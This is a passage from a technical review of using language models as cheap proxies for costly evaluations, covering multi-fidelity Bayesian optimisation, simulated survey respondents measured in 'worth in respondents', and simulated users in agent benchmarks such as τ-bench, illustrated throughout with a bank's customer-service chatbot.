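On COF, a threshold of 0.60 was clearly worse than 0.75. The optimisation also took about 25 rounds to get within 10% of the best value at 0.60, compared with 14 at 0.75. But five runs are too few to distinguish 0.75 from 0.80 or 0.85. The gap of 0.09 between 0.75 and 0.80 on COF is slightly smaller than its standard error. On Fullerene, all six thresholds gave nearly the same yield.

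### What the gate measures

The gate depends on the discrepancy's share of the variance, regardless of the total uncertainty. Suppose the proxy and the discrepancy each contribute a standard deviation of 5 points to the prediction for one version. The total standard deviation is 7.1 points, but the discrepancy accounts for only 50% of the variance, so the gate doesn't trigger a trial. For another version, the proxy contributes 0.2 points and the discrepancy 0.5. The total is only about half a point, but the discrepancy accounts for 86% of the variance, so the gate triggers a trial that the bank hardly needs.

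In the first case, the gate may only delay the trial. Further predictions for similar versions can reduce the proxy's contribution, s_L, if the acquisition function selects the same region again and the language model's predictions there are consistent enough. Once s_L falls below 2.9 points, the share exceeds 0.75.

According to *LABO*, the gate is a safeguard because unreliable predictions make the discrepancy's variance dominate, which triggers experiments. But if the covariance settings are fixed, the formula for s_δ² uses only the locations of the real measurements, so the variance is the same whether the remainders there are one point or twenty. Large remainders increase s_δ² only if the analyst re-estimates the covariance settings from them. *LABO* treats the covariance functions as inputs to its algorithm and doesn't describe how it sets them. At the start there are only three remainders,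 so any estimate would be rough.

The gate would also respond to bad predictions if they drove the scale factor ρ towards zero, because the proxy's contribution ρ² s_L² would shrink and the share would rise. But LABO's formula for ρ has no intercept, so ρ can stay well above zero even when the predictions are worthless. Suppose the real results average 0.5 and the predictions are random numbers drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. With many pairs, ρ approaches the average of f_R × f_L divided by the average of f_L², which is 0.25 / 0.333 = 0.75. A regression with an intercept would give a slope near zero, as would subtracting the average from each set of results before applying LABO's formula.

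A smaller problem is that, in LABO's algorithm, the language model predicts the results of the three starting designs with the real values already in its prompt. The prompt forbids copying past results into the output, but these three pairs of predicted and real results can still make the discrepancy look too small, and at first they are the only pairs LABO has. Later pairs don't have this flaw, because the model predicts each new design's result before the experiment.

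The correlation of 0.81 between predictions and real results comes from the flow-battery task alone. LABO doesn't report how many real results were in the model's prompt when it made those predictions, so the correlation may be lower for a team just starting a search.

### The theoretical guarantee

LABO also has a mathematical bound on its regret, which at each step is the gap between the best possible real result and the real result of the selected design. Added up over T steps, the regret is at most

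C₁ √(T_R β Ψ_R) + C₂ √(T^α β Ψ) + C₃ √(T_L β Ψ).

The first term covers the T_R real experiments in the region where the gate continues to require them. Ψ_R is the most information that T measurements in that region could give about the real function, and Ψ is the same quantity for the whole search space. The second term covers real experiments outside that region before the gate's decisions settle. The number of these experiments grows more slowly than T because α is below 1. The third term covers the T_L steps that use only the language model. The C's are constants, and β grows slowly with T. If the gate confines experiments to a small region, Ψ_R is much smaller than Ψ and the first term is small.

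LABO's theorem assumes that the Kennedy–O'Hagan model is correct, with a fixed ρ and known covariance functions. A language model that is accurate for familiar materials but wrong about unusual ones could easily violate this assumption. The theorem also assumes that the discrepancy's share converges to a limit at every design. LABO nevertheless describes the analysis as making no structural assumptions about the language model.

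The third term has the same form as the bound for ordinary Bayesian optimisation over the whole space, so a total that includes it may be no better. LABO ignores this term because predictions take almost no resources. This is reasonable if only real experiments count, since nobody uses the design selected in a prediction-only step. But the derivation of the term also has a gap, because it relies on a standard result for methods that measure the real function at every step. A prediction-only step makes no such measurement and can't reduce s_δ², so the regret over these steps could grow in proportion to their number.

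### Asking where a simulator is wrong

Han, Lee and Lee (2026), in *LLM-Assisted Multi-Fidelity Bayesian Optimization*, kept a conventional simulator as the proxy and asked a language model where the simulator's errors were larger. Their task was to design a lithium-ion battery with high energy density by adjusting seven variables, such as the thickness and porosity of the electrodes. The proxy took less compute than the detailed electrochemical simulation, but it left out how the electrolyte's concentration varies through the cell. Its results had almost no correlation with the detailed ones (−0.02).

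An expert described in a few sentences what the cheap simulator omitted and when this mattered most, for instance at high currents or with thick electrodes. The language model then compared pairs of designs. For each pair, it judged which design needed the more positive correction after multiplying all the cheap results by one common factor, or it abstained. A Gaussian process turned these judgments into a curve over the whole design space, f_K, which was added to the model:

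f_R(x) = ρ f_L(x) + ρ_K f_K(x) + δ(x).

The detailed simulations determined the size and sign of ρ_K, so they could shrink the language model's contribution or reverse it.

A ranking built from 24 comparisons, 11 of which ended in abstention, almost perfectly matched the order of the true corrections (rank correlation 0.96). Over 20 searches, each with 7 initial detailed simulations and 8 chosen by the algorithm, average regret was 61% lower than with conventional multi-fidelity optimisation. The gain came from finding good designs sooner. After one chosen simulation, 80% of the searches had reached 850 watt-hours per litre, compared with 10–15% for the other methods. By the end, both multi-fidelity methods had found designs of about 860 watt-hours per litre.

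The comparisons also helped separate ρ from δ. With the simulator alone, the estimate of ρ fell from 0.72 to 0.55 as results came in, because it absorbed errors that varied between designs. With the language model's curve included, the estimate stayed near 0.76, close to the 0.77 that the researchers calculated from 256 pairs.

They also tried other questions with the same battery, the same expert description and the same language model:

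| Source of the extra curve | Average regret (lower is better) |
|---|---|
| None (conventional method) | 0.078 |
| Compare the corrections for two designs | 0.030 |
| Score the corrections, all 32 designs in one request | 0.034 |
| Score the corrections, 8 designs per request | 0.088 |
| Score the corrections, one design per request | 0.081 |
| Predict the costly result, all 32 designs in one request | 0.086 |
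| Predict the costly result, 8 designs per request | 0.082 |
| Engineering formula, no language model | 0.033 |

Direct predictions, which LABO uses, gave no improvement here. This doesn't refute LABO, because the language model saw no real results and its predictions largely repeated what the low-fidelity simulator already supplied. When the model scored corrections for 8 designs at a time, its average score stayed between 0.45 and 0.49 in every request, whatever the true corrections were, so scores from different requests were not comparable. The same problem can affect a bank that asks a language model to rate its forty versions in separate requests, so the bank should put them all in one request or ask for comparisons.

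The formula in the last row, which estimates the battery's resistance to moving ions, did almost as well as the language model. Using the formula requires an engineer who knows it, whereas the language model worked from a verbal description.

The quality of that description mattered far more than the choice of language model. With the full description, all four models that Han and colleagues tested reduced average regret, by 24% to 61%. A deliberately false description raised it by about 20%, as did a true but coarse one that suggested using the difference between two of the proxy simulator's outputs as a rough guide. All four models applied this rule to every pair and never abstained. Real data can't repair a ranking that is wrong only in places, although it can reverse one that is entirely backwards. When the researchers removed all information about what the variables meant, every model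 abstained on every pair, and the method became identical to the conventional one.

The bank could try the same approach by describing how its simulated customers differ from real ones and asking which of two versions the simulator overrates more. The description would need to be specific and correct, and "simulated customers are too cooperative" may be as coarse as the one that made the battery search worse.

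### When a cheap source makes things worse

Engineers have studied when a low-fidelity source is worth using. In *Some Considerations Regarding the Use of Multi-fidelity Kriging*, Toal used four mathematical functions as the high-fidelity source and built low-fidelity versions whose correlation with them he could adjust. He then compared the Kennedy–O'Hagan model with a Gaussian process that used only high-fidelity results and had the same total budget.

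The two-source model was never more accurate than a model of the high-fidelity source alone when the squared correlation R² between the sources was below 0.5. Toal recommends using it only when R² is above 0.9 and low-fidelity runs take up 10% to 80% of the budget and outnumber high-fidelity runs. The size of the low-fidelity source's errors mattered much less than the correlation, because the model can correct large errors if they are consistent.

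When the proxy was poorly correlated with the target, extra proxy runs sometimes made the predictions worse. Toal found that the estimate of ρ often stayed well away from zero even when the two were unrelated, so the model kept using the proxy results. In one example, the target was a weighted average of an aircraft wing section's drag at three speeds. A model built from 150 values of this average predicted it with an R² of 0.94. Replacing 50 of those values with proxy results for drag at one speed, which had an R² of 0.95 with the average, raised the model's R² to 0.96. Using drag at another speed, which was unrelated to the average, lowered it to 0.22.

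These limits need some adjustment for language models. In Toal's tests on mathematical functions, a cheap run cost between a half and a twentieth as much as a costly one. At half the cost, the two-source model needed an R² above about 0.9 to be worthwhile, but at a fifteenth or a twentieth, 0.5 to 0.8 was enough. The flow-battery predictions, with an R² of 0.65, are within that range. A language model is usually cheaper still, so the bank gives up few customer trials to pay for it. The remaining danger is that its predictions mislead the search. Toal also measured accuracy over the whole design space, while a search only needs predictions accurate enough to find good designs. Han and colleagues added a cheap simulator that had almost no correlation with the costly one, and it reduced average regret but helped in only 13 of 20 searches.

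The bank also has to estimate R² from its own pairs. Its four versions give an R² of 0.98, which easily passes Toal's test, but the usual 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.37 to nearly 1. With eight pairs and an R² of 0.9, the lower end of the interval would be just above 0.5.

An unsuitable source can harm the search as well as the predictions. Mikkola, Martinelli and colleagues (2022), in *Multi-Fidelity Bayesian Optimization with Unreliable Information Sources*, tested an algorithm with a second source that used a fifth as much of the budget per query as the real function. The search was faster than ordinary Bayesian optimisation when the source was a biased version of the real function, but it never caught up with the ordinary method when the source was an unrelated function. The researchers suspect that the algorithm used too much of its budget learning that the unrelated source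 was useless.

One remedy is to run ordinary Bayesian optimisation as a reference. At each step, the reference method selects the design it would measure next. The algorithm measures that design for real unless the two-source model already predicts its result with a standard deviation below a chosen limit and an alternative query should provide enough information for its cost. With high probability, the final result stays close to what the ordinary method would have achieved, within a margin that the user can control.

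This rule tests the size of the uncertainty, which LABO's gate does not. With a limit of 2 points, the rule would require a trial for the version whose prediction had a standard deviation of 7.1 points, and would allow a language-model query for the one whose standard deviation was half a point. LABO's gate does the opposite in both cases. However, Mikkola and colleagues also assume that the covariance function is known, so their rule can fail too if the model underestimates the size of the discrepancy.

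### Why the top-ranked option is overrated

When the bank picks the version with the highest proxy score, that score is likely to be too high, even if the proxy is right on average. The version usually comes first partly because it is good and partly because the proxy's error happens to favour it.

Let m be the average real result across all versions, V_R the variance of the real results between versions, and V_E the variance of the proxy's errors. If both are roughly normal and the errors are independent of the real results, then

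expected real result = m + [ V_R / (V_R + V_E) ] × (score − m).

The ratio shrinks each score towards the average. It has the same form as the reliability ratio for repeated answers, but V_E includes the discrepancy as well as random noise, so averaging more answers can't reduce V_E to zero.

For example, suppose the forty versions resolve 50% of problems on average, with a standard deviation of 5 points, and the proxy's errors also have a standard deviation of 5 points. The scores then have a standard deviation of 7.1 points, and the highest of the forty should be about 65%. The ratio of real variance to score variance is one half, so the expected real rate of that version is 57.6%. Its score is nearly eight points too high, even though the proxy has no bias across the forty versions.

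The winner's predicted score exceeds its real score by more when there are more versions to choose from, by about 3.6 points with four versions and 11.5 with a thousand. If the errors are normally distributed, searching a longer list still finds a better version on average. But if a few versions have unusually large errors, for example because the judge scores confident wording too highly, those versions may make up most of the top of a long list.

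A regression of real results on proxy scores allows for this effect, because its slope includes the shrinkage. The regression has to be fitted to versions typical of the whole list, and four pairs are too few to estimate the slope well. Subtracting a constant from every score doesn't remove the effect, because the order of the scores and the gaps between them stay the same.

The same proxy is more useful for choosing what to test. With the numbers above, and treating customer trials as exact, the bank can expect these results:

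| Procedure | Customer trials | Expected real rate of the chosen version |
|---|---|---|
| Try five versions at random and keep the best | 5 | 55.8% |
| Take the proxy's top version without a trial | 0 | 57.6% |
| Try the proxy's top five and keep the best | 5 | 60.0% |
| Try all forty and keep the best | 40 | 60.8% |

Running five trials on versions that the proxy selected works almost as well as running forty trials, even though the proxy's R² is only 0.5 and its top score is far too high. This calculation assumes that the proxy's errors on different versions are unrelated. If the judge gives confident wording higher scores, all five finalists may be confident versions with the same inflated scores. The bank can reduce this risk by reserving one or two of the five trials for high-scoring versions of a different kind.

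## Survey studies: simulated answers against real answers

A language model can estimate how many of the bank's customers would let a chatbot reissue a lost card. Researchers test this kind of prediction on surveys that pollsters have already run. They give the model a description of the population, the question and the answer options, ask it to estimate the share of people who chose each option, and compare its estimates with the published results. Because pollsters publish so many results, researchers can collect hundreds of pairs of estimated and published results without interviewing anyone, far more than the bank could get from trials of its agent.

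Some researchers ask the model for the percentages directly, while others have it answer as many imaginary people, one at a time, and average the answers. The second method takes more requests, and Bang and colleagues found no consistent gain from it. With sixteen imaginary people per question, Claude Fable 5.2 was slightly less accurate than when it stated the percentages directly, and GPT-6.1 Sol was clearly less accurate.

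### Worth in respondents

Bang and colleagues express a simulator's accuracy as the number of random respondents who would give an equally accurate result. A survey planner can use this number to estimate how many interviews the simulator could save, which isn't possible from an average error alone.

Suppose 60% of the bank's customers would say yes. The variance of one person's answer, added up over the two options, is V = 0.6 × 0.4 + 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.48. A random sample of n people has an expected squared error of V/n. If a simulator predicts 70% yes and 30% no, its squared error is 0.1² + 0.1² = 0.02, which is the error to expect from 0.48 / 0.02 = 24 people. The simulator may have been lucky or unlucky on this question, so the researchers average V over many questions, average the squared error G over the same questions, and define the simulator's worth as

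r = V / G.

On questions that split 60 to 40, simulated answers worth 6 respondents are typically off by 20 percentage points. Answers worth 23 respondents are typically off by 10 points, and answers worth 49 by 7 points.

The bank can also use r to combine the simulator with a small survey, by counting the simulator's prediction as r extra respondents:

pooled share = (n × sample share + r × simulated share) / (n + r).

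If 30 out of 50 customers say yes, and a simulator worth 23 respondents predicts 70%, the pooled share is (50 × 0.60 + 23 × 0.70) / 73 = 63%. The bank draws its sample at random, so the sampling error is unrelated to the simulator's error. The expected squared error is then

[ n² × V/n + r² × V/r ] / (n + r)² = V / (n + r),

which is the same as for n + r people. In the example, the typical error falls from 6.9 points with 50 customers alone to 5.7 points. With 1,000 customers it would fall only from 1.55 to 1.53 points, so the simulator is useful mainly when the sample is small.

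Prediction-powered inference removes the simulator's bias, but pooling only reduces it. In the example, 23/73 of the simulator's error remains in the pooled share. If the simulator is 30 points too high on this question, the pooled share will be more than nine points too high on average. The rule n + r describes accuracy over many questions, and on some of them the bank would have got a more accurate estimate by ignoring the simulator.

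The bank has to estimate r from other surveys, but the estimate can be rough. Any weight up to twice the true r improves on the sample alone, and a weight of three times r increases the expected squared error by at most 12.5%. Bang and colleagues tested this with sixteen simulators and eight sets of questions, estimating each r from the other sets. The estimates ranged from 7% to 203% of the true value, yet pooling was more accurate than real respondents alone in all 128 combinations at each sample size tested (5, 20 and 100 people).

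### Sixteen models on old and new questions

The older questions came from seven large survey programmes, and a model could have seen the results in training. Bang and colleagues therefore also collected 250 questions that nine pollsters asked in nine countries between 1 October and 6 November 2026, after every model was trained. They compared the models with three predictions that need no model:

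| Source of the prediction | Worth on 961 older questions | Worth on 250 new questions |
|---|---|---|
| Equal shares for every option | 4 | 5 |
| Average real answer to other questions with the same options | 8 | 13 (101 questions) |
| Real answer to the same question in another population | 10 | 17 (24 questions) |
| Five open models with 7 to 27 billion parameters | 6–8 | 7–11 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 21 | 35 |
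| Claude Fable 5.2 | 23 | 49 |

On the older questions, copying the answer from another country was more accurate than any of the open models. Most of the new questions came from the United States and Western Europe, where all the models do better, so the higher figures for these questions don't mean that prediction has become easier.

The averages hide large differences between survey programmes:

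| Survey programme | Claude Fable 5.2 | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| General Social Survey (United States) | 345 | 56 |
| OpinionQA (United States) | 79 | 38 |
| European Social Survey | 45 | 36 |
| International Social Survey Programme | 27 | 25 |
| Afrobarometer | 17 | 16 |
| Latinobarómetro | 17 | 17 |
| GlobalOpinionQA (many countries) | 13 | 12 |

The figure of 345, which corresponds to a typical error of under three points on a question that splits 60 to 40, is a sign of memorisation. The two models perform almost equally on the last four programmes, but on the General Social Survey, whose results are widely cited, one is worth six times as much as the other. The exact figure is uncertain because the comparison uses only 21 questions from that survey. Memorisation can't explain the results on the new questions, which give almost the same ranking of the sixteen models (rank correlation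 0.98). The models didn't simply repeat earlier polls either, since leaving out regularly repeated questions, such as presidential approval, lowered Claude Fable 5.2's worth only from 49 to 48.

The models do worst on populations underrepresented online. For a bank expanding into a new country in Africa or Latin America, a simulator would probably provide less information than twenty real respondents, though the bank might be especially tempted to use one because it has few customers there.

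Errors are also concentrated in a few questions. On three quarters of the older questions, Claude Fable 5.2 was more accurate than its average worth of 23 respondents suggests, but the worst tenth of the questions contributed 51% of its squared error. If V is similar across questions, the model was worth only four or five respondents on that tenth and about 43 on the rest. For a single important question, the bank needs to know which group it belongs to, and it can't learn that from the average.

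### Why more models add little

Models tend to be wrong together, so looking for questions where several models disagree fails to detect the bad ones. The two strongest models were much closer to each other (squared distance 0.011) than to the real answers (0.028 and 0.031). When the best model missed a share by more than five points, the second best missed in the same direction 93% of the time. Bang and colleagues also tried varying the models' weights according to how far these two disagreed, but this worked no better than fixed weights.

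Shared errors also limit how much averaging models helps. If two models are each worth r respondents and their errors have correlation R, their average is worth 2r/(1 + R). Two models worth 20 respondents each would together be worth 40 if their errors were uncorrelated, but only 22 if the correlation were 0.8. Across all 120 pairs of models, the median gain over the better member was 2.7%. Averaging two answers from the same model gained 1% to 3%.

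This is why all sixteen models together were worth only 25 respondents on the older questions. On the new ones, they were worth 50, compared with 49 for the best model alone. Adding similar models wouldn't help much either. On the older questions, the squared error shared by any two models was at least 75% of the best model's squared error. Averaging can't remove this shared error, so no weighted average of models with this much overlap can be worth more than 23 / 0.75 = 31 respondents. The models answered without web search and probably learned from much the same public record, so a model with access to different information might exceed this limit.

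### Why real answers help more

When the simulator makes similar errors across questions, the bank can use a real answer to one question to correct the simulated answers to the others. Suppose the simulator predicts that 70% of customers would let a chatbot reissue a card and 60% would let it change their address. A survey finds 62% for the first question, so the simulator was eight points too high. If it made the same error on the second question, the real figure is 52%. The Kennedy–O'Hagan model makes the same kind of correction when it uses the discrepancy in one case to predict the discrepancy in a similar case.

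If the errors on the two questions are equally large on average and have correlation R, subtracting the whole known error multiplies the simulator's worth by 1 / [2(1 − R)], or 2.5 when R is 0.8. If R is below 0.5, this correction makes the prediction worse. Subtracting only R times the known error multiplies the worth by 1 / (1 − R²), or 2.8 when R is 0.8, and never reduces accuracy on average.

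The bank can also put the real answers in the prompt and let the model decide how to use them. Bang and colleagues tested this on 246 questions from five weekly US polls, always predicting questions whose answers were not in the prompt. Claude Fable 5.2's worth changed as follows:

| Information added | Worth in respondents |
|---|---|
| None | 31.2 |
| Predictions of twelve other models, optimally weighted | 32.7 |
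| Real answers to 3 other questions from the same poll | 38.5 |
| Real answers to 10 other questions | 45.3 |
| Real answers to half the poll (29 questions on average) | 50.5 |

The gain came mainly from including answers from the same poll, not from more recent information. On 206 of the questions, the model was worth 30 respondents without real answers, 31 with answers from other pollsters in the same week, 33 with answers from the previous week's poll and 54 with answers from the same poll. One reason is that surveys often ask the same question about several politicians or institutions. When the prompt included another question from such a group, the model's worth rose from 23 respondents to 125. On the 185 questions without such a match, it still rose by 28%.

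Part of the gain may be specific to the poll. Questions in one poll share respondents and the pollster's methods, so a biased sample can skew the answers in the prompt and the answers being predicted in the same direction. A model that picks up this bias can match the published results more closely without better predicting the opinions of the whole population.

Real answers help most when predicting subgroups. The researchers tested predictions for twenty groups, such as women, younger voters and members of each party. Using the overall result as the prediction for every group was as accurate as surveying 15 members of the group, and asking Claude Fable 5.2 without any real answers was as accurate as surveying 27. Including the overall result in the prompt raised this to 163. Adding the model's predicted difference between the group and all respondents to the real overall result achieved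 most of this gain, reaching 116.

An earlier survey that asked the same question can be even more useful, so a bank that asked its customers the question last month should start with that result. For 44 questions that the weekly poll repeated, the previous result alone was worth 286 respondents, Claude Fable 5.2 alone was worth 86, and the model with the previous result in its prompt was worth 390.

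Asking people the question itself is still more valuable per interview than asking them related ones. Each respondent adds one to the worth on a question they answer, whereas 100 respondents who answered half the questions added only 19 on the other half. With 50 interviews per question, asking 50 people everything and pooling the results with those from Claude Fable 5.2 (worth 81) was better than asking 100 people half the questions and having the model predict the rest (worth 72).

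The main findings also held on two later polls, which the researchers set aside until they had finalized their method. On these polls, the best of eleven models was worth 33 respondents, and all eleven together were worth 34. Using real answers to half the poll multiplied the models' worth by 1.5 to 2.5.

### What can be guaranteed for a new question

A simulator's worth describes its average accuracy, which is little help in judging how accurate it will be on any one question. Huang, Wu and Wang (2025), in *How Many Human Survey Respondents is a Large Language Model Worth?*, instead look for an interval that contains the real answer to a new question with a chosen probability, such as 95%.

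The researchers have a language model answer as k imaginary people and calculate an interval from the answers, much as if they came from a real sample. Choosing k is difficult. Suppose 40% of real people would say yes, but 60% of the simulated people do. In their illustration, six or fewer simulated answers give an interval too wide to be useful, and 18 or more give one so narrow that it excludes the real 40%.

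To choose k, they use past questions with real answers. They raise k for as long as the intervals miss the observed human average on at most 2.5% of these questions. The limit is half of 5% because sampling error in the observed average can hide up to about half of the cases where an interval misses the true average. They then simulate k answers to the new question and calculate its interval in the same way.

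With m past questions, the interval for the new question contains the true value with a probability of at least about 95% minus √(2/m). In their test on US opinions, the researchers used 231 questions to choose k, which gives a guaranteed probability of 86%. With 50 questions, it would be 75%. In their tests on questions not used to choose k, the intervals contained the true value at a rate close to or above the target.

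Huang and colleagues also divide k by a factor that they use to widen the intervals, and interpret the result as a measure of the model's quality. They compare a language model to a machine with a small group of real people hidden inside, one of whom answers each request. Asking it a million times reveals the group's average opinion, but nothing more about the population. By this measure, GPT-4o was equivalent to about 58 people for questions about US opinions, the most of the eight models tested. For predicting whether pupils would answer school maths questions correctly, every model was equivalent to about 20 people or fewer.

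These numbers are not directly comparable with r. k depends on errors close to the largest, because the interval has to contain the real answer on nearly all questions, whereas r depends on the average squared error. When Bang and colleagues applied a version of the formula for k to their own data, the results were typically a little over half of r, although the models ranked in nearly the same order.

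*Model-Free Assessment of Simulator Fidelity via Quantile Curves* (Iyengar, Lin and Wang, 2025; International Conference on Machine Learning, 2026) estimates the distribution of the discrepancy over questions. For each percentage of questions, its curve gives a limit that the discrepancy should not exceed on that percentage. The curve can therefore distinguish a simulator that is slightly wrong on every question from one that is badly wrong on a few, which a single number can't do.

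The real answers come from samples, so the analyst can't observe the exact discrepancy. Suppose 60% of 500 people say yes, and a confidence interval for the population runs from 55% to 65%. If the simulator says 70%, the analyst records the largest gap the interval allows, which is 15 points. Sorting these worst-case gaps over all past questions gives the curve. Some of the confidence intervals will miss the true value, so the analyst has to read the curve at a slightly higher level. If the intervals contain the true value 87% of the time on average, the analyst reads the bound for 90% of questions at the 0.87 × 90% + 13% = 91.3% level.

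Iyengar and colleagues tested GPT-4o, GPT-5 mini, Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen 3 235B on 235 questions from the World Values Survey. All four were more accurate than random answers on over 80% of the questions, but they did badly on the hardest ones. GPT-4o had the lowest error curve throughout. A risk-averse team can compare simulators by averaging this curve over the worst 10% of questions. With only 50 people per question, the worst-case estimates of the gaps between simulated and real answers were much larger than the actual gaps, but with 500 or more they were closer.

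The published curves use a form of the guarantee that holds when the number of past questions is very large. For 235 questions, the paper's formula gives a much weaker guarantee. An analyst who wanted to bound the discrepancy on 90% of new questions with 95% confidence would have to use the largest gap in the set, and even then the guarantee would cover only about 80% of questions.

Both methods assume that the past questions and the new one are independent draws from the same pool. If the bank's pairs come from political questions and it wants to ask about chatbots and lost cards, neither guarantee applies. Even within one pool, a 95% guarantee is an average, so it can hold even if the intervals are wrong on every question about new technology, provided that such questions make up no more than 5% of the pool.

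### Individuals and groups against simple baselines

A simulator can match a population's answers well and still be wrong about individuals or groups. Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026), in *When Synthetic Users Fail*, gave four models the demographic profiles of real survey participants, such as their age, sex and education, and asked how each person had answered. Ten questions came from the General Social Survey and sixteen from the World Values Survey in 63 countries, with about 100 people per question. The main baseline was a lookup table, which predicts the most common answer among real people with a similar profile. The shares of exact matches were:

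| Source of the prediction | US attitudes | Values in 63 countries |
|---|---|---|
| Lookup table | 58.9% | 38.8% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 58.7% | 17.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 56.3% | 23.6% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 56.9% | 24.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 49.6% | 17.9% |

The models did better when they gave a probability for each answer, but the best model only equalled the lookup table on US attitudes and reached 27.7% on values. A logistic regression on the same demographic information reached 62.2% on US attitudes. The models' answers were also further from the real ones on average than the lookup table's, which matters because exact matches are a harsh test on a ten-point scale.

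The lookup table uses thousands of real answers to the question it predicts, which the bank wouldn't have for a new question. The comparison shows that the models add nothing where such data exist, but not that a team without such data could do better than a model.

When the models gave probabilities, they did well for whole populations, and their overall distributions of answers on US attitudes were close to the real ones. But they greatly exaggerated the differences between groups. Political views explain about 1.5% of the variation in Americans' real confidence in banks, but up to about 67% of the variation in the simulated answers. On the government's role in providing for people, education groups differed by less than 5 points in the real answers and by 74 points in Claude Sonnet 4.6's answers.

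We should expect some exaggeration when a model gives one answer per person. If 55% of one group and 45% of another would say yes, the best single guess is yes for everyone in the first group and no for everyone in the second, which turns a 10-point gap into a 100-point one. But the models also exaggerated differences when they gave probabilities, and the larger Claude model did so more than the smaller one.

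A marketing team could easily act on such a difference. For each question, Chen and colleagues checked whether the group with the most extreme real answers also had the most extreme answers when Claude Sonnet 4.6 simulated them. It did not in 50% of the US comparisons and 72% of the international ones. In 28% of the international comparisons, the simulated groups differed by at least 25 points while the real ones differed by no more than 10.

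A model's predicted differences can still be useful if it doesn't exaggerate them too much. If the real gap between a group and the whole population is 4 points, using the overall result for the group gives an error of 4. Adding a predicted gap of 7 points reduces the error to 3, but adding one of 9 points raises it to 5. A model that more than doubles the real gaps therefore makes the estimates worse when the bank already knows the overall result. This may be why adding the gaps predicted by GPT-6 Luna, one of the weaker models that Bang and colleagues tested, reduced the worth of the overall result from 15 to 11, while adding those predicted by Claude Fable 5.2 raised it to 116.

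### From opinions to changes and behaviour

Survey comparisons show how accurately a simulator predicts the level of real answers on questions like those asked, not how accurately it predicts the effect of a change. Suppose the bank wants to know whether a new description of its chatbot would make more customers willing to use it. One simulator overestimates the share of willing customers by 8 points for both descriptions, so it predicts the difference exactly. Another is 4 points too high for the old description and 4 points too low for the new one. It would score better in a survey comparison, but its predicted difference is wrong by 8 points.

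Survey comparisons also score one question at a time. The bank may want to know whether the customers who distrust chatbots are the same ones who often lose their cards. A simulator could correctly predict the percentage of customers in each group and still be wrong about how much the groups overlap.

Real survey answers record what people say, and people may act differently. A customer who tells a pollster that a chatbot could reissue a lost card may still ask for a person after losing one. If the bank cares about what customers do, the survey result is a surrogate outcome, and even a simulator that reproduces it perfectly will be wrong by the difference between what customers say and what they do.

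## Agent tests: simulated users against real users

The bank needs whole conversations to measure how its agent copes with customers, because survey answers can't be used to measure this. Either a person or a language model can play the customer.

### How τ-bench tests an agent

*τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) is a test of this kind, with 115 tasks for an online shop and 50 for an airline. The agent receives the company's policy and a set of tools, which are programs that read or change a database. A language model plays the customer. It receives an identity and wishes that the agent can't see, and writes messages one at a time, without seeing the agent's tool calls, until it ends the conversation. In one task, the customer wants to return a water bottle and exchange a pet bed and an office chair for the cheapest versions. If the shop allows only the return or the exchange, the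 customer wants whichever saves more money, and wants to know how much each would save.

A fixed rule then scores the result:

reward = (database correct) × (information given),

where each factor is 1 or 0. For this customer, the return of the bottle must be the only change to the database, and the agent's messages must contain the amounts 54.04 and 41.64. The conversation can take any course, but the rule works only if each task has exactly one right outcome. Yao and colleagues ran each shop task more than 40 times and checked the instructions of those that rarely or never succeeded.

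Simulating the customer cost 23 cents per shop task in 2024. The rule misses some faults. For example, an agent that processes a return without asking the customer to confirm it breaks the policy but still earns the reward. The simulated customer also makes mistakes, and in one case accepted the wrong lamp without checking its features. Yao and colleagues point out that real customers have limitations too. But the test is realistic only if simulated customers make similar mistakes about as often as real ones. Researchers can check this by replacing the simulated customer with a person and keeping the agent, the tasks and the rule the same. The success rate is then f_L with simulated customers and f_R with people.

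### Success by difficulty and by group

In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri and colleagues made this comparison on 18 of the shop tasks, with GPT-4o as the agent. They first ran the shop tasks five times each with GPT-4o also simulating the user, then chose three tasks for each possible number of successes, from zero to five. The simulated success rate on the 18 tasks was therefore 50%. They recruited about 40 people per group in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria, and each person attempted four tasks.

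The agent succeeded 45.2% of the time with the American participants. That is only five points below the simulated rate, but larger errors in opposite directions partly cancelled out. On tasks that had never succeeded in simulation, it succeeded with people 30.8% of the time. On tasks with a simulated rate of 60%, it succeeded with people only 39.0% of the time. If w_i is the share of human conversations at difficulty level i, the average size of the error is

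difficulty gap = Σ w_i × |real rate at level i − simulated rate at level i|,

which came to 15.1 points.

Part of this pattern comes from how the researchers measured difficulty. They sorted the tasks by their success in five simulated runs, then compared real users with those same runs. Some tasks failed all five runs by chance. If the true success rates with simulated users were spread evenly from 0 to 100%, a task with no successes in five runs would succeed in 14% of further runs on average, and a task with three successes would succeed in 57%. The two errors would then be about 17 and 18 percentage points instead of 31 and 21. They would still be large, but each is based on only three tasks.

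The error also depended on who the customer was:

| Participants | Real success rate | Real minus simulated | Difficulty gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| US, Standard American English | 50.6% | +0.6 | 11.7 |
| US, African American Vernacular English | 39.4% | −10.6 | 20.3 |
| The same, aged 55 and over | 33.4% | −16.6 | 20.5 |
| India, aged 18–34 | 46.2% | −3.8 | 18.9 |
| Kenya, aged 18–34 | 43.5% | −6.5 | 15.6 |
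| Nigeria, aged 18–34 | 43.7% | −6.3 | 17.6 |

The difference between the two American groups remained after the researchers adjusted for age, education, experience with AI and task difficulty. All the speakers of Standard American English were White and all the speakers of African American Vernacular English were Black, so the study can't separate dialect from other differences between the two groups. The oldest group in the table had only 22 people. The differences between countries were small enough to be due to chance.

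Across all 115 shop tasks, the score ranges from 67.0% when Claude Sonnet 3.7 plays the customer to 75.9% when Claude Sonnet 4.5 does. This nine-point spread is nearly as wide as the gap between the two American groups.

Seshadri and colleagues also read 45 failed conversations with people and 45 with simulated customers to see who had caused each failure. With people, the customer alone caused 62% of the failures and the agent alone caused 24%. With simulated customers, the customer alone caused 40% and the agent alone caused 49%. A bank that studied only simulated failures would probably put too little effort into helping the agent recover from customers' mistakes.

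### The User-Sim Index

In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap*, Zhou and colleagues compared 31 simulators with 451 people, three per task, on all 165 tasks, using GPT-5.2 as the agent. The agent succeeded more often with most of the general-purpose simulators than with people. It succeeded less often with four models trained to imitate users or human conversation, which the researchers attribute to those models' difficulty in following complicated instructions.

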